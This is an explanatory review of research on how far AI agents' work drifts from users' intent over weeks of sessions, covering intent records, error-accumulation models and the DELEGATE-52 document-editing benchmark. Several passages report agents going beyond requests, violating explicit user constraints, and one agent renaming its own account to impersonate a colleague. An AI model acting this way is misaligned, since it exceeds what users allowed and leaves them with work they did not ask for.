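# Measuring how far AI work diverges from user intent over weeks of collaboration

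## What counts as divergence between a user's intent and an AI's work?

Divergence from user intent is the difference between what a person wants a piece of work to be and what it has become with an AI system's help. Many writers call the growth of this difference "drift". It matters most in long collaborations. Someone may spend six weeks building an application, writing a book or running a study with an AI system, find every day's result acceptable, and still end up with something they did not want. Measuring divergence requires stating what the user wants, describing the work in the same terms and comparing the two. The result for the same piece of work can nearly double depending on what it is compared with.

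### Agents, sessions and what carries over

Agents do much of this work. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines them as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". If a user types "fix the failing tests", a coding agent may use its tools to run the tests, read the errors, find and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. All of this can happen in one turn, which is one user message and the system's response to it. A session is a continuous run of turns, and a project of several weeks contains many sessions.

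An agent's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for the company's coding agent, the window holds the conversation, file contents, command outputs and standing instructions. When the window fills up, the software replaces the history with a summary so that the agent can continue, a process called compaction. The summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

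An agent starts each new session without the earlier conversation, unless the user resumes an old one. Only files carry over, including the work itself, any standing instructions the user has written down, and any notes the agent has saved. An agent that opens those files in week 6 may be unable to distinguish a decision the user made from an error that went unnoticed in week 2. This is why it is useful to measure cumulative divergence, which is the divergence present in the work after many sessions, including any left uncorrected from earlier ones.

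### Intent and stated instruction

Intent is what the user wants the work to be or do, whether or not they have said it. The stated instruction is what the user has told the system, and it may be incomplete or out of date. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes an agent that does what its user instructs from one that does what its user intends, and adds that even a clearly expressed intention may be faulty. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) treats intent as a condition that the user's wish places on the outcome. This definition is convenient for measurement because one can check whether a piece of work meets a condition.

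*Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) argues that the difference between intent and instruction used to do less harm because developers could fill in what a thin task description left out. They knew the system, remembered earlier discussions and could ask a colleague. An agent has only its context and training, so it may invent or ignore whatever it hasn't been told, and the result still looks complete. The paper draws on practice at one software company of about 50 people, and its controlled evaluation is still in preparation, so it offers a plausible mechanism but does not measure the size of the effect.

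One could also measure the agent's understanding. *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines "task alignment" as the similarity between the specification the user has in mind and the one the agent infers. But an agent can infer the right specification and implement it badly, so a good score for understanding doesn't show how far the work has diverged.

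### Four sources of divergence

An AI's work can diverge from the user's intent because the system makes a mistake, such as leaving out a requirement or implementing it wrongly. The system may also add something the user never requested, or keep following a stale requirement that the user has replaced or withdrawn. Or what the user wants may change while the work stays the same.

Records of real use contain examples of most of these. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions with Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and other coding agents. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which pushback (a user message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure in the system's work) exposed a mismatch. One episode could carry several labels:

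- in 38.3% the agent violated an explicit constraint;
- in 27.0% it misread the request, for example by building infinite scroll where the developer wanted separate pages;
- in 17.8% it wrote faulty code;
- in 10.2% it went beyond the request.

In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the request, so whether to call these misreadings errors depends partly on how much one expects an agent to infer or ask.

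That study has no separate label for stale requirements. The closest is a cause called "context loss", assigned to 4.3% of episodes, which includes agents that went back to an earlier interface style. The true share of stale requirements could be higher or lower, because the method finds only what drew pushback. It misses cases where a developer quietly fixes a line or never notices that an old rule is still in force.

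Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, define the failure as a result that the superseded version of a request still influences, not the user's revision itself. They also point out that a requirement can still affect the work after it is deleted, because the agent may have based plans and choices on it that remain.

### Three references for the comparison

Divergence is always divergence from some statement of intent, and there are three obvious candidates.

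The original brief is the easiest standard to measure divergence against. It is dated and fixed, and the user wrote it before seeing any of the system's work. But it leaves out everything the user has learned or decided since. Worse, an evaluator who relies on it counts following a withdrawn requirement as success.

Current intent means the requirements that still hold after every addition, replacement and withdrawal so far. To check work against it, someone has to keep an intent record, which is a written, dated list of those requirements. The list leaves out anything the user hasn't said, and usually how firmly the user holds each item. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 published interactive AI systems and found that almost none distinguished a tentative wish from a settled commitment.

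The remaining candidate is the user's judgement on seeing the result. It captures wishes that no list contains, but misses requirements the user has forgotten and faults they cannot see, such as a bug in code they never read. The result also influences the judgement. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), nine people graded a language model's output. Two of them began with the rule that every extracted name must be a proper noun, but wanted to relax it to "most" after seeing how often the model fell short. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that its participants' criteria also changed as they read outputs, and that it is unclear how much of this was a real change of standards and how much was a reaction to the particular texts.

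A theoretical paper suggests that every choice of reference will have this kind of problem. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which preferences an AI system should serve when a person's preferences change. A therapy chatbot that serves a man's initial preferences may go on encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he would later have questioned. A system that serves later preferences can gain by making the person easier to satisfy. They compared eight rules and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. The paper concerns the goals developers train systems to pursue, but anyone measuring divergence over six weeks of work must also choose which of the user's preferences to measure against.

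For most purposes, current intent is the best of the three, and keeping the original brief alongside it shows how much the user's intent has changed.

### A worked example: the budgeting app

Suppose a user asks an agent to build a budgeting app and starts with ten requirements, R1 to R10. R4 asks for monthly budgets and R7 for a summary by e-mail. In week 3 the user replaces R4 with weekly budgets and withdraws R7. In week 6 the app meets R1, R3, R5, R6, R8 and R10. It still has monthly budgets and sends the e-mail. It also has a savings-goal screen that nobody requested.

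| Item | Original brief | Current intent | App in week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R3, R5, R6, R8, R10 | yes | yes | yes |
| R2, R9 | yes | yes | no |
| Old R4: monthly budgets | yes | no | yes |
| New R4: weekly budgets | no | yes | no |
| R7: e-mail summary | yes | no | yes |
| Savings-goal screen | no | no | yes |
| **Number of items** | **10** | **9** | **9** |

A simple measure of the distance between two lists is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct items that appear in both. It is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

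The app and the original brief share eight of eleven items, so the distance is 1 − 8/11 = 3/11, or 0.27. The three mismatches are the missing R2 and R9 and the extra screen. The app and the user's current intent share six of twelve items, so the distance is 1 − 6/12 = 0.50. This comparison adds three mismatches, because the monthly budgets and the e-mail now count as faults and the weekly budgets count as missing. The comparison with the original brief misses these three, which all come from user changes that never reached the app.

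The distance also depends on how one lists the requirements. An ignored replacement counts as two mismatches here, one for the old item still present and one for the new item absent, while an ignored withdrawal counts as one. If one treats R4 as a single item with the wrong value, the distance from current intent becomes 5/11, or 0.45. Splitting a broad requirement into three narrow ones would change the distance again. *Take It From Here* (2026) offers a sensible rule for dividing requirements into "requirement atoms", which are complete requirements that can change independently of one another. The formula also gives a missing core function the same weight as an unnecessary screen. Weighted scores are meant to correct this.

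Zhang and colleagues build a benchmark with changing requirements from the same kind of list, a finite set of goals that the user adds to, deletes from and replaces. They acknowledge that this suits only tasks that can be broken into separate goals. Such a list works reasonably well for a budgeting app but much less well for the tone of a memoir.

The user's reaction to the app can change the score even if the app stays the same. Say the user opens it in week 6, likes the savings-goal screen and decides to keep it. The screen is then a requirement, and the distance from current intent falls from 0.50 to 5/12, or 0.42. If the user has also grown used to monthly budgets and accepts them, the distance falls to 3/11, or 0.27. It is the same whether the user now prefers monthly budgets or is only resigned to them.

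### Why the list is incomplete at the start

Users often cannot write down everything they want on the first day, for reasons that Ram and colleagues sort by what the user knows. On some details, any reasonable choice will do. On others, the user has an answer in mind but has not conveyed it, perhaps because they can recognise a good result without being able to describe it. Ram and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". On still other details, the user has no answer yet and forms one only when faced with alternatives.

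Clarifying questions help mainly when the user already has an answer. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a personal essay and finds the first draft wrong without knowing why. The user can't usefully answer "What type of unique tone do you want?" They realise that they want something restrained but still revealing only after seeing one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. The paper models intent as a set of requirements that grows during the conversation. It assumes that users never go back on a requirement, so the model cannot represent the withdrawal of R7.

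In software and research, too, users may discover what they want after the work has started. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) studied videos of people programming by conversation with an AI. One creator didn't realize the application needed a stop button until they tested it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on AI-guided mathematical discovery, argues that users typically don't fully know how to describe their objective before they start, and work it out by experiment.

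Large-scale records suggest that this is how people usually work. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) classified 74,998 messages that developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Only 5.9% asked for something new, while 24.8% asked for a modification of existing code and 7.2% redirected an assistant whose output ran but wasn't what the developer wanted. The median session had three messages, so these figures describe short exchanges and are weak evidence about whole projects.

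### A change of mind is not the system's error

*Programming by Chat* traces the revisions to two causes. Some messages bring the assistant back to what the developer wanted all along, and others ask for something different because the developer's goals or the surrounding system have changed. The two can look alike in a log, so a measure that counts every revision as a failure would penalise the assistant for working with a user who is learning.

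Suppose that in week 3 the budgeting app had met all ten original requirements exactly, so its distance from current intent was zero. When the user announces the two changes, the distance immediately rises to 3/11, or 0.27, although the agent has done nothing wrong. This correctly reflects the work that remains. The distance becomes evidence against the system only if the agent has had the chance to act on the changes and the old requirements persist. If the user changed their mind and told nobody, the app would diverge from intent just as much, but the fault would lie in the stated instruction, which is out of date.

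Each entry in an intent record needs at least two dates: when the requirement changed and when the system received the change. It should also show who proposed the change. Ram and colleagues warn of "induced" intents, which are system suggestions that users later mistake for their own ideas, and they found that systems seldom record who contributed what. Without that record, nobody can later tell whether the savings-goal screen stayed because the user wanted it or because it was already there.

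## Do small deviations accumulate, level off or arrive in jumps?

In week 6 the budgeting app was at a distance of 0.50 from what its user wanted, which could have happened in several ways. Small mistakes may have built up over most sessions because nobody fixed them. The agent may have made most of its mistakes early, after which corrections kept pace with new ones. Or a single bad session may have caused nearly all of the divergence. The distance we should expect in week 12 depends on which of these happened, even though the app in week 6 is the same. In this section, a deviation is one point on which the work differs from the user's current intent.

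### A constant error rate

The simplest model treats a task as a series of steps, each of which the agent gets right with the same probability p, whatever happened before. The chance of getting t steps right in a row is then pᵗ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives the length of task that the agent completes without error at that rate:

H = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show how small gains in accuracy let an agent complete much longer tasks. For a success rate of one half, H is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle a task about ten times as long. Requiring an 80% chance of finishing without error reduces H at p = 0.99 to about 22 steps.

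The formula assumes that the agent never corrects itself and that any error ruins the task, which is too strict for most projects. Over 100 steps, an agent with p = 0.99 makes one error on average and has a 37% chance of making none. The formula counts the other 63% of cases as failures, even if the only error is a wrong date format. It therefore estimates how soon the first deviation will appear. The expected number of deviations grows linearly, by one every 100 steps.

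On longer tasks, agents' failure rates appear to fall as the task goes on, though the data at first seemed to support a constant rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks fitted a model with a fixed chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive element. Ord dropped this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because an analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that the estimated failure rate fell during the task for every model.

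Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such data cannot answer the question, because the short and long tasks are different tasks and vary in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure at each step and the other half a 1% risk. The average risk is 5.5% at the first step but only 2.2% at step 21, because by then most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks. The risk within each task is constant in this example, but the average could fall even if the risk within every task were rising.

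To see what happens inside a task, Zhao gave the small open model Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic with either 24 or 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both. In the first experiment, the model got those shared steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. In a follow-up, Zhao traced most of this difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Errors also came faster in the second half of the 48-step runs than in the first. A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, showed both effects on longer chains, so the error rate was not constant even for simple arithmetic.

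### When earlier errors cause later ones

An agent's own earlier mistakes could be one reason its error rate rises. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and nearly all were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

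The researchers tracked two scores, and both fell. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so it counts only new errors.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the whole history was correct, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 remained nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. But the more errors the researchers added, the worse these models did. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text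 will tend to continue an error-filled record with more errors.

Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before each answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they did not refer back to those answers. Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step were still affected. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but only because this task requires nothing older than the last total.

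An agent on a real project can't ignore its earlier output in this way, because that output is the code or draft it has to extend. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a closer case. It gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems along with incorrect draft solutions, and told them to check the drafts first. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a single wrong draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. Qwen3-32B belongs to the family that had escaped self-conditioning, but its accuracy still fell from 65% to 41%. GPT-5 lost less than one percentage point on those problems and about six on the following year's. Labelling the draft as wrong did not remove the effect. Thinking therefore offers less protection when the model has to work with the faulty material, though the strongest models in this test were only slightly affected and are now more than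 a year old.

Agents that use tools show a related pattern. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed about 7,000 runs by 22 models on 108 office and software tasks. It counted a tool call as off-path if most successful runs by other model families had not used that tool. After one off-path call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path. This may partly reflect agents using the same unusual tool several times in a row, and an unusual tool is not always a mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a clearer case of repeated error, though only in six small models. These models were more likely to write a faulty tool call after seeing it fail, and repeated it exactly in 19% of cases.

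### Divergence that levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They measured how far a model's behaviour was from a reference model's at each turn of a conversation and found that the gap fluctuated around a stable level.

Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each point in a reply, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token y, and p(y) is the reference model's probability, then

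D = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

D is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. It becomes large when the tested model favours tokens that get very little probability from the reference. If the tested model gives two tokens 50% each and the reference gives them 90% and 10%, D is 0.51.

The reference model was GPT-4.1, which received the user's original goal and the conversation so far. In one task, the tested models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while new messages asked for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. In the other task, they played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and flight-booking conversations.

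To estimate where divergence settles, the researchers fitted a straight line to its change from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + bD + noise

If b is negative, high values of D tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and the average change is zero at the equilibrium, D = −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives an equilibrium of 20.4. When the researchers reminded the model of the goal at set turns, the estimate was 17.6. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, however, the estimate rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. In the shopping and booking conversations, reminders reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% in all three models tested.

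A negative b is weaker evidence of a stabilising force than it seems. If D at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, an unusually high value would tend to be followed by a lower one, and the fitted b would be about −1. Four of the six published values lie between −0.96 and −1.25. The value behind the 17.6 figure is −2.44. Taken literally, this means that a value one unit above the equilibrium leads to one 1.44 units below it, then to one about 2.1 above it, with the swings continuing to grow. Such short conversations provide too few points for a reliable estimate, so it is safer to treat 20.4 and 17.6 as rough average levels.

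The study still provides evidence that divergence does not have to grow with every turn, but only for conversations of about ten turns with simulated users and a goal that never changed. It tested LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen2 models that are small or old by current standards. It also used GPT-4.1 as a proxy for the user's intent, so a model that made the same mistakes as GPT-4.1 would score zero divergence. Most importantly for long projects, each turn of the rewriting task produced a new version of the passage, so a mistake in one version did not have to remain in the next.

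### New deviations and the stock left in the work

The two results are compatible if we distinguish how often new deviations appear from how many remain in the work. Turn accuracy in the running-total task measures the rate of new errors, and KL divergence also describes how a model behaves at a given turn. Neither measures how many old mistakes a six-week project still contains, which also depends on corrections.

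Suppose each session adds n new deviations, after the user and the agent have corrected a share c of those already there. The stock then changes as follows:

new stock = (1 − c) × old stock + n

If each session adds n new deviations and a fraction c of the uncorrected ones is fixed, the number of uncorrected deviations levels off at n/c, where corrections equal additions. With two new deviations a session and a quarter of the total corrected each session, it levels off at 2/0.25 = 8. With no correction, it grows by two a session without limit.

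| Sessions | A quarter corrected each session | 5% corrected each session | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 16.1 | 20 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 25.7 | 40 |
| 30 | 8.0 | 31.4 | 60 |

The rate of new deviations is the same in all three columns, so measuring it alone would not show which project is in trouble. In a short study, slow levelling off could also look like unlimited growth. If people correct 5% of the accumulated deviations each session, the total eventually levels off at 40, but after five sessions it is only one deviation lower than it would be with no correction.

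Self-conditioning, in which existing deviations cause new ones, raises the level at which the stock settles. If each existing deviation causes 0.1 new ones per session, this partly offsets the quarter that people correct, and the stock levels off at 2/(0.25 − 0.1), or about 13. If each causes 0.25 or more, the stock grows without limit.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how a deviation can persist without any new errors. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a series of records and wrote down a running count. Left alone, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one of the model's recorded counts by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one correctly and the count stayed ten too high. When a reminder of the correct count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. These reminders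 stated the correct count, which a general restatement of the goal might not do. In a separate test, irrelevant text before each step caused counting errors in all 20 runs.

Correcting a quarter of the stock each session is an assumption, and the nearest measurements come from single runs. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps on two tests of tool use. That figure is the share of errors the agent ever fixed during the run, whereas c is the chance that each remaining deviation is corrected in each session, so 19% can't be used as c. If an agent fixes 19% of its errors soon after making them and never returns to the rest, about 1.6 of every two new deviations become permanent and the stock grows without limit.

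Some deviations are also easier to notice than others. *ASIWorld* (2026) placed agents in a simulated survival world, where they usually recovered from explicit errors, such as a rejected building site, but lost track of details when no error message prompted them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model examine 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 31%, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct themselves. In a project, hidden faults would still accumulate even if the user promptly fixed every visible one.

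Leaving fewer errors uncorrected does not always improve the outcome much. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference, but a single remaining error can also be enough to prevent completion.

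### Rare large failures

Deviations may also arrive many at a time, for example if an agent rebuilds half of the budgeting app from an outdated plan. Users can cause jumps too, as with the two changes in week 3.

Averaging across projects hides jumps. Suppose each session has a 1 in 20 chance of a failure that adds 40 deviations, and otherwise adds none. The average is two per session, so if nobody corrects anything, the average project has 20 deviations after ten sessions, the same as if every session had added two. But about 60% of projects have none, and the rest have at least 40.

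There is some evidence of sudden failure. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine small or older models on artificial tasks. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success declined roughly as the formula pᵗ predicts, where p is the accuracy per step and t is the number of steps. In the other eight, success stayed high up to a certain task length and then collapsed. However, these collapses differ from rare random failures, because they depend on task length and would hit most runs at about the same point. The paper's forecasts for longer tasks are less useful than these measurements because they contradict its own formula. With its average step accuracy of 0.61, the chance of completing eight steps is about 2%, but the paper gives 42%. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of repeated document editing covered in the next section, is a more direct test.

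A sudden failure can also result from a much earlier error. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. They also describe a run in which a few early actions did the damage. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

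Lee, by contrast, found no clear difference between the first halves of successful and failed runs, and concluded that failure is gradual. Both findings can be true, because Lee tracked only which tools the agents used, and an agent can act on a false belief for a long time while still using the usual tools.

To distinguish the three patterns, researchers have to follow the same projects over time and count the new, corrected and remaining deviations in each session. If deviations accumulate steadily, most sessions add a few and the total remaining keeps rising. If they level off, new ones still appear but corrections catch up with them. If they arrive in jumps, most sessions add none and a few sessions add nearly all of them. The separate counts are needed because a flat total could mean either that corrections match new deviations or that nothing has gone wrong since the last jump.

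Each deviation should count towards the session in which it entered the work, even if someone finds it weeks later. Otherwise a thorough review in week 6 would make five weeks of slow accumulation look like one bad session. Repeating the same project several times would also help distinguish steady accumulation from rare failures, because totals should vary much more between repeats if failures are rare. Few people can repeat six weeks of work, so the best evidence on how long deviations last comes from records of real projects, which a later section examines.

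## How much do documents change when an AI edits them again and again?

Counting the deviations in a document requires knowing exactly what it should contain, which keeps changing in a long project. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark in which every second edit reverses the one before it. After each pair of edits, the document should match the original.

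### Edits that cancel out

The benchmark covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, crystallography files and Python code. Laban and colleagues collected about six real documents of each kind, each 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and prepared five to ten editing tasks for most of them. Each task has two instructions, one to transform the document and one to reverse the transformation. The researchers call this a round trip and chain ten together, which makes 20 interactions. Each interaction is a new session in which the model receives the current files, some related files it doesn't need and a single instruction, with no record of earlier interactions.

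One of the documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one task, the model splits the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. Suppose the ledger has 100 transactions, and the model loses three while splitting it and gets two amounts wrong while merging. A simple score that counts correct transactions would be 95%. In the next session, the model receives this damaged ledger, perhaps with an instruction to convert the amounts to euros. However well it does this, it cannot recover the three missing transactions, because it never sees the original.

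Some edits destroy information even when the model makes no mistake. Rearranging the sections of a report, for example, erases their old order. In such cases the instruction requires the model to save the old order in a separate file, so that a perfect editor could undo the change.

For each kind of document, Laban and colleagues wrote a scoring program that extracts the parts that matter and compares them with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does. General-purpose similarity measures agreed only moderately with these programs, a weakness discussed in a later section.

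A model could get a perfect score by ignoring both instructions. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. In 93.8% of them, the model being tested had attempted all or part of the task. In 16.7%, it had attempted only part. A partial edit leaves less to reverse, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

### How much the models lost

All 19 models in the test lost content as the chain went on. After 20 interactions they had lost 50% on average, and the best three (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost 25%. These percentages are points on the scoring programs' scale, which counts some parts of a document for more than others, so a loss of 25% doesn't mean that exactly a quarter of the lines are wrong.

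The table's last column shows how much content each model would have kept if it had continued to lose the same share of what remained as it did in the first two interactions.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
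| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 had almost the same score after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test can poorly predict the results of a long one.

Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python was the main exception to the decline in scores, with 17 of the 19 models reaching that level. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 of the 52 domains. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, documents with a lot of repetition, numbers and symbols were better preserved than ordinary prose.

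Longer documents degraded more. In a separate test on five kinds of document, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of a 1,000-token document after 20 interactions but only 59.9% of a 10,000-token one. After two interactions, the gap was seven points. Irrelevant files also did more harm after more interactions. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20.

### Slower loss, in large steps

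All five models in the table kept more of the content than they would have if every round trip had removed the same percentage as the first. GPT 5.4's first round trip removed 5.7% of the content, and its tenth removed 0.8% of what was left.

Part of this slowdown probably comes from the study's design. Most documents have fewer than ten editing tasks, so tasks repeat before the chain ends, and repeated tasks do less new damage. When GPT 5.4 performed the same task ten times in a row, it kept about 87% of the content, compared with 67% when the tasks varied. A user who asks for something new in every session might see less of a slowdown. Averaging over fragile and sturdy documents may also contribute, as in Zhao's example of easy and hard tasks.

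All four models tested kept losing content when the researchers extended the chain to 100 interactions. GPT 5.4 fell from 72.9% after 20 interactions to 58.7% after 100.

Individual documents mostly deteriorated in a few large steps, although these averages suggest a gradual decline. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least ten points in one round trip a critical failure. Such drops account for 81% of GPT 5.4's losses and a larger share of every other model's. By the end of the chain, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had at least one critical failure. The published averages imply that these runs lost about 48 points each to critical failures, while smaller drops removed about six points per run. This is close to the pattern of rare large failures, although a ten-point drop in one round trip can consist of many separate mistakes.

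Users can notice missing content more easily than wrong content. A ledger that has lost 20 transactions is visibly shorter, but one with 20 wrong amounts looks complete. Missing items account for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, the two weakest models. The stronger models, Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, did less damage, but missing items account for only 22% to 27% of it, and the rest is content that is present but wrong.

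### From lost content to unmet intent

DELEGATE-52 measures one kind of divergence from intent unusually well. Each pair of instructions cancels out, so after every round trip the user wants the original document back, and any loss is a change nobody asked for. But a model still gets full marks if it carries out an instruction badly in a way that it can later reverse. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by the researchers, describes the benchmark as a stress test and notes that the scores do not cover whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user.

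The fresh sessions resemble a long project, in which only the files carry over, but the test is otherwise harsher than much real work. Every task restructures the document, whereas many everyday edits change one sentence or one cell, so 20 interactions don't correspond to a particular number of weeks. The test also has no one reviewing the results. A user who saw that half a ledger had disappeared would restore yesterday's copy. Since most of the loss comes in large drops, even a quick look after each edit might prevent much of it, though users would miss wrong amounts more often.

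The test is also easier than real work in some ways, because the documents are short and each instruction includes all the information the model needs, whereas real users often leave some out. The 25% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much a user would lose over several weeks.

### Tools that change only part of a file

Laban and colleagues gave editing tools to four GPT models, and all four did worse with them, by an average of six points after 20 interactions, even though an agent with tools can leave most of a file alone. GPT 5.4 scored 71.5% without tools and 68.3% with them.

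The setup may explain much of this. The model had tools to read, write and delete files and run Python code, but no tool for replacing a single passage. Unless it wrote code to do that, it had to write out the whole file again, as it did without tools. GPT 5.4 wrote out whole files in about half of its tasks. Microsoft accepts that the setup does not represent production systems, which can add checks and specialised tools, but gives no figures for how much these help.

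Two later studies suggest that the editing method matters a great deal. In *RevGuard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a software layer that turns the user's instruction into a contract specifying what the agent may change in a particular version of the files. The software saves only the exact result it has previewed. The researchers planted faults to see which ones reached the saved files. In 900 test cases across several models, the setups with contracts saved none of these faults, while each setup with ordinary, unmanaged patches saved more than a hundred. A safe form of whole-file replacement succeeded in fewer than 5% of tasks. Because the faults were planted, the experiment shows what the software can block but provides little evidence of how many faults agents introduce on their own.

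*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) goes further by taking the editing away from the model, which only names a field in a configuration file and its new value. An ordinary program then makes the change. According to the paper, the strongest models rewrite whole files faithfully most of the time, but the program is more reliable and changes nothing else. Nearly all of the 83 test tasks used the same file, and the method can only change values that already exist. The model can also still propose the wrong change.

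Neither study used the tasks in DELEGATE-52, so they don't show how much of the 25% loss better tools would prevent. Newer models will probably reduce the loss as well. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o kept 14.7% of the content after 20 interactions, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, kept 71.5%. The published scores only cover models from early 2026 and earlier.

### Repeated rewriting of prose

DELEGATE-52 includes some fiction, but it can only use edits with one correct way to undo them, which rules out requests like making a memoir warmer. Research on prose therefore often copies the telephone game. A model rewrites a text, the same model or another rewrites the result, and researchers compare the later versions with the original.

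*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) used such chains to track changes in a text's positivity, toxicity, difficulty and length. The researchers found that texts could move towards typical values, called attractors. A bias too small to matter in one rewrite may therefore add up over many. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of translations and found that longer chains often distorted the information more. Stricter instructions reduced the distortion, as did lowering the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random.

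The strength of a claim matters more to a researcher than either of these properties. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one example, a report gives lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the paraphrase presents it as the explanation. The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. People often disagree about such judgements, but GPT-5.4 mini's answers were closer to the consensus of 129 human annotators than the average annotator's were.

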